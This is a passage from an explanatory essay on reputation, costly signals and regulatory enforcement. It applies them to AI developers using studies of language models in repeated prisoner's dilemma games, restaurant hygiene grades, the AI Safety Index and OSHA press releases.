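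In Friedman and Oprea's eight-round games, cooperation broke down earlier when the temptation to defect was greater. In the last game of the session, it typically lasted until round six when a lone defector gained little over mutual cooperation (g = 0.67), but typically broke down between rounds three and four when the gain was large (g = 4).

### Language models that know the number of rounds

Researchers have begun to run the same games with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Its ten cooperation games included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Each prompt gave the rules, the total number of rounds, the current round and the full history of the game.

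Affonso reports round-by-round figures for nine of the models.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
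| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated about as often in the last round as in the one before. Across all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent defected. This is close to tit-for-tat, so the last-round cooperation rate of 57 per cent probably depends a good deal on how many opponents were still cooperating by then. In terms of Kreps and colleagues' model, Opus 4.6 looks more like the committed type than an ordinary player imitating it.

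Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round nine and never in round ten. Affonso compares this with the reputation-building equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues, and notes that the Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation in their written reasoning until the last round, when they used words such as "defect". But the choices alone do not show that the model was trying to influence anyone's beliefs. Gemini 3 Pro and the other frontier models in the study played only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat. With the standard payoffs, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, and a player can work that out without considering hidden types.

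The pooled figures are also an imprecise test of backward induction, because they combine games for which it makes different predictions. It predicts no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in one of the ten games, players share a resource that collapses if they take too much, so even self-interested players should hold back a little in the last round. The estimates for the frontier models are based on fewer than a hundred games each, because Affonso ran each pairing of model, game and opponent only once.

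Affonso contrasts the models with people, who the paper says typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. The contrast depends on how experienced the people are. With practice, participants in Embrey and colleagues' experiment cooperated in only 3 or 4 per cent of last rounds. The models had no memory of earlier games, so beginners make a fairer comparison. In the older experiments with eight or ten rounds, beginners cooperated in 14 to 37 per cent of last rounds. Three of the Claude models were well above that range, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 were well below it. Unlike the models, the people were also playing for money.

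These figures describe particular versions and may be a poor guide to later ones. Over all rounds, cooperation fell from 50 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent in Gemini 3. A client with long experience of one version could be badly wrong about the next. The theory allows for a firm whose type changes rarely and at random, but a developer replaces a model on purpose and usually announces it.

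### Stated lengths, random endings and hidden ones

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six language models a version of Dal Bó's experiment. Some prompts stated that the game would last one, two or four rounds. Others stated the probability that it would continue after each round, set so that the expected length was also one, two or four rounds.

| Expected rounds | People, fixed length | People, random ending | Models, fixed length | Models, random ending |
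|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

The first row casts doubt on whether the models really share people's preference for cooperating when the ending is random. A game with no chance of continuing is the same as a game of one round, and people treated the two alike. But the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt described the single round as a game with zero chance of continuing. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models were reacting to language about the future rather than to the incentives.

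The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude 3.5 cooperated every time in the version with a zero chance of continuing, and 37.5 per cent of the time when told that there would be one round. The four models other than the two Claude models cooperated about 9 per cent of the time on average in both versions. With four rounds expected, those four cooperated slightly less under a random ending than under a fixed one, the reverse of what people did. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, almost always defected. So this study gives little support to the idea that language models in general cooperate to protect future payoffs.

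These games test backward induction only if the players know when the game ends. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct their own earlier work on this point in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, language models could exchange promises before each move, and they cooperated around 90 per cent of the time through the fifteenth and last round. The paper's first release treated this as a departure from the backward induction solution. But the prompts had shown only the current round number, not the total, so the models had not been told which round was last and that solution does not apply.

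Their audit also found that a limit on reply length had caused some models to return empty answers, and that the software had silently recorded a fixed action in place of each one. The error affected all of the games they studied and invalidated the reported profile of one model, Kimi K2. An experimenter who saw only the recorded moves could easily have mistaken the substituted actions for a strategy. Affonso's prompts did state the number of rounds, and Affonso excluded unreadable answers, which were less than 1 per cent of the total.

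## Signals of safe practice to users

In the reliance game, clients learn about a firm only from how it treated earlier clients. Real firms also publish safety policies, pay for certificates, offer warranties and let inspectors in, hoping to win trust when they have no record or one that proves little. Economists call such observable acts signals. A costly signal is one whose cost makes it less attractive to a firm that does not intend to take care.

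### What a signal adds to a reputation

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to signals when we write beliefs as odds. A reputation of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19 that the firm is committed to care. When a client sees a signal, those odds change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of committed firms that send it ÷ share of ordinary firms that send it).

Suppose 80 per cent of committed firms publish a safety policy and 20 per cent of ordinary firms do. Committed firms are then four times as likely to publish, so a published policy raises the odds that a firm is committed from 1 to 19 to 4 to 19, and its reputation from 5 to about 17 per cent. The reputation of a firm that publishes nothing drops to about 1.3 per cent. If ordinary firms notice this and start publishing as often as committed ones, the ratio falls to 1 and clients learn nothing about a firm's commitment from its published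 policy, even if the policy is accurate.

The required ratio depends on how much assurance the client demands and how long the dealings will last. If a client demands 95 per cent assurance from a firm with a 5 per cent reputation, a single dealing requires a signal that is 361 times as common among committed firms as among ordinary ones. With ten periods left, a ratio of about 28 is enough to start the relationship, because even an ordinary firm then has business to protect and the client needs a reputation of only about 60 per cent.

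Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, calls a signal "fakeable" to the extent that a developer can easily send it without doing what it is supposed to indicate. She argues that an explicit promise to behave ethically signals ethical intent only if the developers who make such promises do behave better. She also points out that making signals expensive, the obvious remedy, may not work because a developer in a competitive market may not survive the expense.

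### Why spending alone cannot separate the firms

Suppose n periods remain and clients will rely on a firm only if it sends a certain signal, which they take as proof of commitment. A committed firm that sends it takes care every time and earns n. An ordinary firm that sends it can earn slightly more, n + c, by taking care until the last period and then cutting corners. The signal therefore separates the two only if it costs a committed firm less than n and an ordinary firm more than n + c.

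With n = 10 and c = 0.5, being believed is worth 10 to a committed firm and 10.5 to an ordinary one.

| Cost to a committed firm | Cost to an ordinary firm | Who gains by sending the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Both |
| 10.2 | 10.2 | Only the ordinary firm |
| 11 | 11 | Neither |
| 5 | 10.3 | Both |
| 5 | 11 | Only the committed firm |

Spending that costs both firms the same cannot signal safe practice. As the price rises, the committed firm is the first to become unwilling to pay, so an expensive headquarters or advertising campaign would, if anything, be a bad sign. A signal can work only if it costs the committed firm less than the ordinary firm, by more than c. The most the ordinary firm would pay to fake the signal also rises with the amount of business at stake. With 100 periods left it would pay up to 100.5, so a test that was too expensive to fake for a small contract may well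 be worth faking for a large one.

A warranty does not meet the condition, because ordinary firms would offer it as well as committed ones. Careless firms have more accidents to pay for, but an ordinary firm can avoid that extra expense by taking care in the last period too. In the earlier example, where cutting corners raises the chance of an accident by 0.4 percentage points, a promise to pay more than 125 after each accident makes cutting corners cost more than it saves. An ordinary firm that takes care in every period pays the same under the warranty as a committed firm, about 1.25 over the ten periods, and earns the same 10.

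Clients also cannot tell a committed firm from an ordinary one by any signal whose cost depends only on what the firm does, because an ordinary firm can always do what a committed one does. Such a signal can still make the difference unimportant, because with a large enough warranty both firms take care to the end, as they would with a forfeitable bond.

Legal liability gives firms the same incentive, but it is a signal only if a firm can choose to accept more of it, for example by leaving a disclaimer out of its contracts. Both depend on the firm being able to pay. If a firm can pay at most 20 before going bankrupt, cutting corners raises its expected payout by at most 0.08, however much it has promised.

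A signal separates the types only if its cost depends on something an ordinary firm cannot easily copy. Open inspection may meet this condition. A committed firm has already trained its staff and maintained its equipment for its own reasons, so an inspection takes little more than time. If an ordinary firm would first have to spend 11 on bringing its plant up to standard, it will refuse inspection. Inspection no longer separates the types if an ordinary firm can pass by tidying up for a day.

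### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, applies the idea to artificial intelligence. The paper mainly covers how governments and companies can make their intentions credible to one another, but its four kinds of cost apply equally to a company addressing its customers.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example |
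|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on backing out of a public commitment | A public promise to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, after the signal | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can recover some of it | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

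A firm that ties its hands with a promise loses nothing if it keeps the promise. What an ordinary firm loses depends on what happens if it breaks the promise. To deter a breach in the last period of the reliance game, the firm's expected loss from public anger, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out, must exceed 0.5. A firm can also withdraw a promise before breaking it, so the promise ties its hands only if withdrawal would also bring a substantial loss.

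Sunk costs fail the condition by definition if both firms pay the same for the same facility, but they can show how long a firm expects to stay in business. An ordinary firm that privately knows it has four clients left would pay at most 4.5 to win their trust, and one with ten left would pay at most 10.5. A client who sees a firm spend 5 can therefore conclude that it is not about to close. In the reliance game, an ordinary firm takes care when it is not about to close.

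Installment costs are harder to judge. An ordinary firm that plans to take care in nine periods out of ten will pay a yearly verification fee as readily as a committed one. The signal's value depends on whether verification would detect the lapse in the tenth period, which the size of the fee does not affect.

Reducible costs look the most promising, since a firm earns part of the money back by taking care. Suppose a tool costs 12 and returns 0.4 in each period in which the firm takes care. A committed firm recovers 4 and pays a net 8, while an ordinary firm that lapses in the last period recovers 3.6 and pays 8.4. Both firms buy the tool because both still come out ahead, the ordinary firm by slightly more. Buying the tool distinguishes the committed firm only if an ordinary firm has so little use for it that it recovers less than 1.5.

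CSET illustrates installment costs with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The delay lost Anthropic sales and attention it could not get back, and CSET reads it as a sign of willingness to avoid a hasty race. Under the separation condition, the delay is informative if a developer that dislikes racing minds waiting less than one that cares only about money, and if the money-minded developer would have given up more by waiting than it could gain in trust. Lost sales alone are not enough, because both kinds of developer would lose them. Customers also have to know that the product was ready, since holding back an unfinished one loses no sales.

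*The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland centre CPPPE, describes how Anthropic published a 244-page account of a model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 without intending to release the model to the public. Anthropic judged the model's ability to attack computer systems too dangerous for general release and gave access to selected technology partners instead. Customers could see that the model existed and what it could do. But a developer worried only about lawsuits might have made the same choice, and partner access may have recovered some of the lost revenue, so the decision is weaker evidence of commitment than the sacrifice suggests.

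### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Much of the empirical debate about whether any of this reaches customers concerns restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens there. Within a month the county had voted to make restaurants display the results of their hygiene inspections. From January 1998 inspectors left each restaurant a card showing an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself if it was below 70. Restaurants had been inspected before, but the cards gave diners the results.

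Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined three years of inspections with quarterly revenue from tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors arrived at random times, so some restaurants had cards months before others. Each city in the county chose whether to make display compulsory, and until a city did so, its restaurants received cards but did not have to display them.

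Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. When display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 per cent at those with a C. For a restaurant with the average annual revenue of $260,000, an A was therefore worth about $13,000 a year more than a B. Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3 per cent, under compulsory display, after allowing for two changes in how inspectors marked. They rose by 3.25 points where display was voluntary, though those restaurants may have been preparing for display to become compulsory.

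Scores can also rise because inspectors become reluctant to give a B that will hurt a business. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found that they fell by 20 per cent. Officials and commentators later cited this figure in many debates about introducing grades elsewhere.

The finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced hospital admissions in Los Angeles has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from a peak. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found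 the same apparent effect. After they corrected the comparison, the estimated effect disappeared.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to the rest of California, but reported that the fall was pronounced only in comparison with the centre and north of the state and was insignificant in comparison with the rest of the south. Ho and colleagues add, in an earlier version of their critique, that a few outbreaks account for most admissions, so better-designed comparisons could miss even a substantial effect. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether the grades prevented illness.

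Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue and offer no evidence against them. Diners do seem to have responded to the cards. But the inference from better scores to cleaner kitchens has lost its support, because it relied on the hospital data to show that inspectors had not simply become more lenient.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study in San Francisco, comes closer to measuring demand after a safety failure. It examined what happened when the review site Yelp began to show official hygiene scores. Purchase intentions, inferred from what people did on the site, fell by 12 per cent for restaurants with low scores relative to the others. The researchers then helped to design an alert that appeared only on the pages of restaurants with serious violations, and intentions fell by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely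 to get a second one. The alert used the same low-score threshold as before, so much of its effect must have come from making the failure harder to overlook.

### When good firms stay silent

If firms can prove their quality at no cost, theory predicts that almost all of them will. The best disclose to distinguish themselves, the next best disclose so that clients do not take them for worse, and so on until only the worst stay silent. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether their grades appeared online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58 per cent of inspections led to a posted grade.

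Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less. But among those with an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is countersignalling, in which a restaurant that customers already think well of shows its confidence by not disclosing. Silence then comes from both the best and the worst firms, so it changes a client's odds in the formula only slightly. A client who treats every silent firm as careless would turn away some of the best firms.

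### Users who trust and users who check

Users of AI products often have to do their own checking, for instance by verifying a chatbot's answers or finding out whether anyone has audited it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. It studies a model with no committed types, in which users and developers copy whichever strategies are earning more, and examines where this imitation leads.

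A developer is either safe or unsafe throughout its relationship with a user, which lasts ten rounds in the main example. The developer gains 4 per round from adoption, safety costs it 0.5, and an unsafe developer pays a penalty set by law. The user gains 4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Some users always adopt, and others never do. The rest check the product, at a cost, and stop using it if it turns out to be unsafe. Some of these users check every round, while others check only a quarter of the time after three good rounds, which cuts their checking costs by more than half.

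Users who check give developers a strong incentive to be safe. When users check, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round, while an unsafe one makes a single sale and averages at most 0.4, even if the law imposes no penalty. But once every developer is safe, a user who never checks gets the same product without the expense of checking. Other users copy this behavior, and checking dies out. A developer facing only trusting users then does better by being unsafe whenever the penalty is below 0.5.

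For very large populations, Bashir and colleagues work out which outcomes can last.

| Outcome | Condition for it to be stable |
|---|---|
| Users adopt without checking, and developers are safe | The penalty exceeds the cost of safety |
| Users adopt without checking, and developers are unsafe | The penalty is below the cost of safety, and even an unsafe product is of some use |
| Users do not adopt, and developers are unsafe | An unsafe product leaves users worse off |

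The conditions in the first and last rows can both hold at once, in which case the outcome depends on where the population starts. A high penalty preserves safe development once it is established but does not guarantee that users and developers will reach it.

With a penalty of only 0.1, the result depends on the cost of checking. When that cost is low, enough users keep checking for all developers to become safe. At 0.5 per round, the population cycles between vigilance and complacency, and safety rises and falls accordingly. At 1, users stop checking, developers exploit them, and adoption collapses. The paper recommends keeping the cost of checking low and penalties meaningful.

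Easy checks are plausible for a wrong answer about tax law but much less so for a rare disaster, because even years of use without one would teach a user very little. The model also leaves out the central problem of the reliance game, that a developer can be safe for nine rounds and unsafe in the tenth. Users who relax after three good rounds therefore run less risk in the model than they would with a firm that plans ahead.

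### When the press does the checking

Journalists can check whether developers act safely on behalf of many users. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market with no legal penalties, where bad coverage is the only deterrent to unsafe development. The paper mentions cases in which coverage changed a company's conduct, such as OpenAI's removal of contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticizing it.

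In the model, a user can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow one of two kinds of outlet. A good outlet charges its readers, investigates developers and identifies each correctly with probability q. A bad outlet is free and is right half the time. In the main example q is 0.9, so a favourable report from a good outlet multiplies the odds that a developer is safe by 9, which would raise a reputation of 5 per cent to about 32 per cent.

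Adoption is worth 0.4 to a developer. If every user follows a good outlet, a safe developer sells to 90 per cent of them and an unsafe one to 10 per cent, so a developer gains from being safe if safety costs less than 0.32. In general, the cost must be below (2q − 1) times the value of adoption, where q is the probability that coverage is right. If safety costs 0.1, coverage has to be right more than 62.5 per cent of the time. In the simulations, where not everyone reads the good outlet, safe development breaks down once safety costs more than about 0.25.

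A user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product, loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one, and pays 0.1 for good coverage. With these payoffs, paying for coverage is the best choice only when between about 41 and 82 per cent of developers are safe. Below that range, users do better to adopt nothing, and above it, they do better to adopt everything without paying for coverage.

The upper limit produces cycles like those in the checking model. Good coverage makes developers safe, so users stop reading it. Unsafe developers then move in, and users start reading again. The lower limit produces traps. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6 per cent led to a market in which every developer is unsafe and nobody adopts. A market in which everyone adopts and every developer is safe is never stable unless safety costs nothing. In simulations of smaller populations,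 where people occasionally try something new, the market could escape the trap.

These outlets always investigate if their readers pay. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, let commentators decide for themselves whether to do the work. A commentator gains reputation from a correct recommendation and loses it from a wrong one. By the model's payoffs, investigating is worthwhile only if

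chance that a guess is wrong × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating.

A commentator whose guesses are wrong half the time will investigate only if an investigation costs less than half of what the commentator has at stake. If users ignore the recommendations, commentators have nothing at stake and don't investigate. So coverage needs an audience that cares about accuracy as well as journalists who can supply it. Both models also assume that an investigator can find out how a developer behaves. A press that reports only accidents would give readers a much weaker signal.

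### A report card for AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the nearest thing to a hygiene grade for AI developers. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers.

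Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They sent each company a questionnaire, which five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew. The experts applied fixed standards but chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
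|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

"Safety frameworks" are companies' published plans for managing severe risks. "Existential safety" means preparation for future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

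The index separates the companies clearly, but partly by how open they are. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to tell poor practice from poor transparency. It cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. One of the indicators is whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire. A developer that took care but said little about it would score badly, just as an A-grade restaurant in Maricopa County would have if it had stayed silent. Good writers could also raise a developer's score with little effort.

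The reviewers recognised that companies can publish safety commitments without following them. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, in some cases making the pledge depend on what competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". The index also concludes that reassuring public statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and lobbying, so their stated commitments were an unreliable guide to practice.

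These pledges were attempts by the companies to bind themselves, which works only if backing out does them serious harm. In the index, at least, it did them little. Of the four companies, only OpenAI has a lower overall grade than in the previous edition. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's are unchanged, and Meta's has risen. The overall grade averages many other things, so this does not show that the reviewers forgave the companies for backing out. But a customer who looked only at the grade would hardly have noticed that they had.

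### Do users act on such ratings?

The index contains no data on whether anyone switched developers because of it, and the models of users and media assume a response instead of measuring one. So any argument that AI ratings influence demand must rely on evidence from other markets, and the comparison with restaurants is not encouraging.

Diners in Los Angeles saw a restaurant's hygiene grade on the way in, could usually find another restaurant nearby, and risked falling ill themselves. Revenue had not responded to hygiene scores that diners did not see. The AI grades are in a long report that few people will have open when they choose a chatbot, and a business that has built its software around one model cannot switch as easily as a diner can. Showing the grade at the point of sale might help, as the alert did on Yelp. A researcher could test this by comparing sign-ups with and without the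 grade.

A prominent grade would still have less effect where the index is most critical. A user who picks a chatbot with better privacy protection benefits personally, but a disaster caused by a future system would harm customers and everyone else, whichever product they had chosen. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues exclude such harms for much the same reason, as their model covers only the safety of the immediate user. A user who switches to a safer developer bears all the inconvenience and barely reduces the wider risk, so even a well-informed, rational customer may have no reason to act on the grade.

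## Signals of safe practice to regulators

A client who doubts a firm can only avoid it, but a regulator can inspect its plant and fine it for violations. A firm's record therefore affects how often it is inspected as well as what outsiders think of it. But regulators cannot inspect every firm, and the law often caps fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, give the example of limits of $5,000 a day on environmental penalties. Yet many firms comply even when the expected fine is smaller than the cost of complying.

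### Inspecting firms by their record

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington explained this with a regulator that sorts firms into two groups. Firms in the good group face few inspections and small fines, and firms in the target group face more of both. A violator caught in the good group moves to the target group. A firm that inspectors find complying in the target group has a chance of moving back. Cason and Gangadharan restate the model and supply these numbers:

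| | Good group | Target group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection per period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine for violating | 10 | 150 |
| Effect of an inspection on standing | A violator moves to the target group | A complying firm moves back with probability 90% |

Suppose complying costs 200 per period and the firm gives each period's costs 90 per cent of the weight of the period before. In a single period it would violate in either group, because 200 exceeds both expected fines. If the game never ends, its best plan is to violate in the good group and comply in the target group. Its expected discounted costs are then about 599 starting in the good group and 877 starting in the target group, so good standing is worth about 277. Complying in the target group costs 50 more than the expected fine, but it brings a 45 per cent chance of regaining good standing,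 which is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277, or about 112. Economists call this extra incentive to comply "leverage".

The threat of losing good standing is weaker. A violation in the good group costs the firm 10 in expected fines and about 50 in expected loss of standing, far below 200, so the firm stops complying as soon as it returns to that group. It spends about 69 per cent of periods there and complies only in the other 31 per cent. A good record in this model is therefore no evidence of current care. The scheme still produces some compliance, whereas spreading the same number of inspections evenly would make the expected fine only 88, even with the higher fine, and the firm would never comply.

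The unlimited horizon matters less here than in the reliance game. With one period left, a firm in the target group complies only if compliance costs less than 150. With two periods left the limit is 207, with ten it is 342, and with no end it is about 353. A firm in the target group with a cost of 200 therefore fails to comply only in the last period. The target group still faces the higher expected fine in that period, so firms have a reason to leave it beforehand, and compliance doesn't unravel. The result depends much more on the assumption that the regulator sticks to its rule to the end.

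Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 Purdue University students, using these numbers and a 90 per cent chance of another period. When complying cost 200, the model predicted that students in the target group would never violate if an inspected, complying firm had a 90 per cent chance of moving back, and would always violate if the chance was 10 per cent. They violated 37 per cent of the time in the first case and 49 per cent in the second, so leverage reduced violations by far less than predicted. The best explanation was that people choose a more profitable plan more often, but not always.

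Field evidence is also mixed. Cason and Gangadharan report that Helland (1998) found American pulp and paper mills facing more frequent inspections for one or two quarters after a detected violation, as the model requires. In Canadian data on petroleum storage, Eckert (2004) found that inspections deterred later violations only slightly. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result may fail if firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for the same puzzle, which is that an agency tolerates some violations to obtain more compliance elsewhere.

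*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) proposes a rule that moves firms into the target group at random and lets them out only after an inspection finds them complying. This rule requires fewer inspections than Harrington's scheme, but it makes good standing even less informative about a firm's conduct.

### The regulator's own reputation

In Harrington's model, the regulator never has to decide whether a case is worth pursuing. A real regulator may find that prosecuting a single violation takes more staff and court time than the result is worth. That regulator is in the same position as the weak chain store, with firms as the entrants and fines in place of price wars.

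Suppose firms decide one after another whether to violate a rule, and everyone sees how the regulator responds. A strict regulator always fines violators. An ordinary one would rather not prosecute each case, but it values a later firm's compliance more than the cost of one prosecution. A firm complies if it thinks the chance of a fine exceeds b, its saving from the violation divided by the fine. Kreps and Wilson's solution applies directly.

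Suppose the prior probability that the regulator is strict is 1 per cent. If the fine is 1.25 times what a violation saves, b is 0.8 and every firm complies while at least 21 firms remain. If the fine is five times the saving, b is 0.2 and every firm complies while at least three remain. A regulator with larger fines can therefore preserve its reputation until much closer to the end.

Early enforcement matters most when the regulator starts with too little reputation to deter anyone. With b = 0.8, ten firms to come and a 1 per cent initial probability that the regulator is strict, the first firm violates. An ordinary regulator would fine it only about 6.5 per cent of the time, so a fine raises the probability of strictness to about 13 per cent. The next firm is then indifferent between violating and complying. If the regulator does not fine the first firm, every later firm violates.

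An ordinary regulator never fines the last violator, and it becomes less reliable about fining shortly before that. A director with a known leaving date may likewise become lax, and firms that expect this will start testing the rules before the director leaves. The effect depends largely on whether firms attach the reputation to the director or to the agency. If permanent staff decide which cases to pursue and expect to deal with the same industry for years, a director's departure need not have this effect.

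Evidence from American pulp and paper mills suggests that firms learn from how a regulator treats others. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine for water pollution cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional fine reduced violations much more than an additional inspection did. In an earlier version, Shimshack and Ward (2002) describe this as the regulator gaining credibility with all firms by making an example of one.

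### Publicizing violations

A fine can build a regulator's reputation only among firms that hear about it. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases about large penalties to local news outlets and trade publications. The threshold for a release was $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cut-off as a natural experiment. A workplace fined just over the threshold probably differs little from one fined just under it, but OSHA was much more likely to publicize the first. Johnson therefore compared later inspection results at other workplaces near each group. According to the American Economic Association's summary, a press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations at nearby companies. Injuries also fell, which makes it less likely that employers had only become better at satisfying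 inspectors.

Johnson's 2022 slides, also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, report that after a press release, workplaces in the same industry up to 50 kilometres away improved. On average, they improved about 75 per cent as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match one press release. That estimate is less certain than the finding that publicity works. Johnson told Safety+Health (*‘Regulation by Shaming’*, 2020) that it rests on several assumptions and depends on how many similar workplaces lie within range.

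The penalties on either side of the cut-off were nearly the same, so publicity, rather than the size of the penalty, changed employers' behaviour. Employers may have feared their workers more than OSHA. Johnson finds evidence that they complied to avoid costly responses from workers. Publicity had a much larger effect where unions were strong, and its effect was also larger where local newspapers were robust. The American Economic Association warns that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the policy.

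Publicity can also bring the regulator information. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, link press releases to more tips from employees, which lead to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. Employees often know whether a firm takes care long before an accident reveals it, so their tips reduce the monitoring problem that makes accident records poor evidence.

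### When a firm reports its own failure

Suppose a firm finds a leak before anyone else does, and inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of detecting it and fining the firm 10,000. Staying silent costs the firm 2,500 on average, so it will report the leak if the fine for doing so is below 2,500. If the regulator fines reported leaks as heavily as detected ones, reporting costs 10,000 for certain, and the firm stays silent.

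*Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) describes Kaplow and Shavell's (1994) result that a lower fine for firms that report their violations need not weaken deterrence. If that fine equals the expected fine for staying silent, a firm considering a violation expects to pay the same either way, and the regulator saves the cost of inspecting firms that report. In other models Stafford reviews, firms choose how much care to take, and a cheap way to report accidents can make them less careful beforehand.

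Stafford adds the possibility that a firm repairs the damage and tells nobody. If the repair leaves no trace, the firm pays no fine, so a discount on the fine cannot persuade it to report. Stafford instead rewards reporting with better standing in a version of Harrington's scheme.

In her numerical example, inspectors visit 5 per cent of firms in the good group and 25 per cent in the target group each period. A firm in the target group that reports a spill pays 100 and has an 80 per cent chance of moving to the good group. If it repairs the spill quietly, its chance is only 5 per cent, because it must first be inspected and then be lucky. With a discount factor of 0.9, reporting is worthwhile if good standing is worth more than about 148. If reporting brings the full fine and no improvement in standing, the firm always does better to conceal the spill.

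In this model, the firms that report their spills are those that will take less care once they are back in the good group. A firm that takes full care in both groups gains nothing from lighter inspection, so it repairs its spills without reporting them. This result depends on inspections costing a careful firm nothing and on unreported repairs staying secret. As Stafford notes, disclosure has further benefits if a regulator can detect and fine a violation that the firm has already corrected.

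Rewarding firms for reporting spills has two opposite effects on deliberate pollution. Some firms that did not control pollution in either group start controlling it and reporting spills in the target group. Others stop controlling pollution in the good group because, if inspectors catch them, they can now return to that group by reporting spills.

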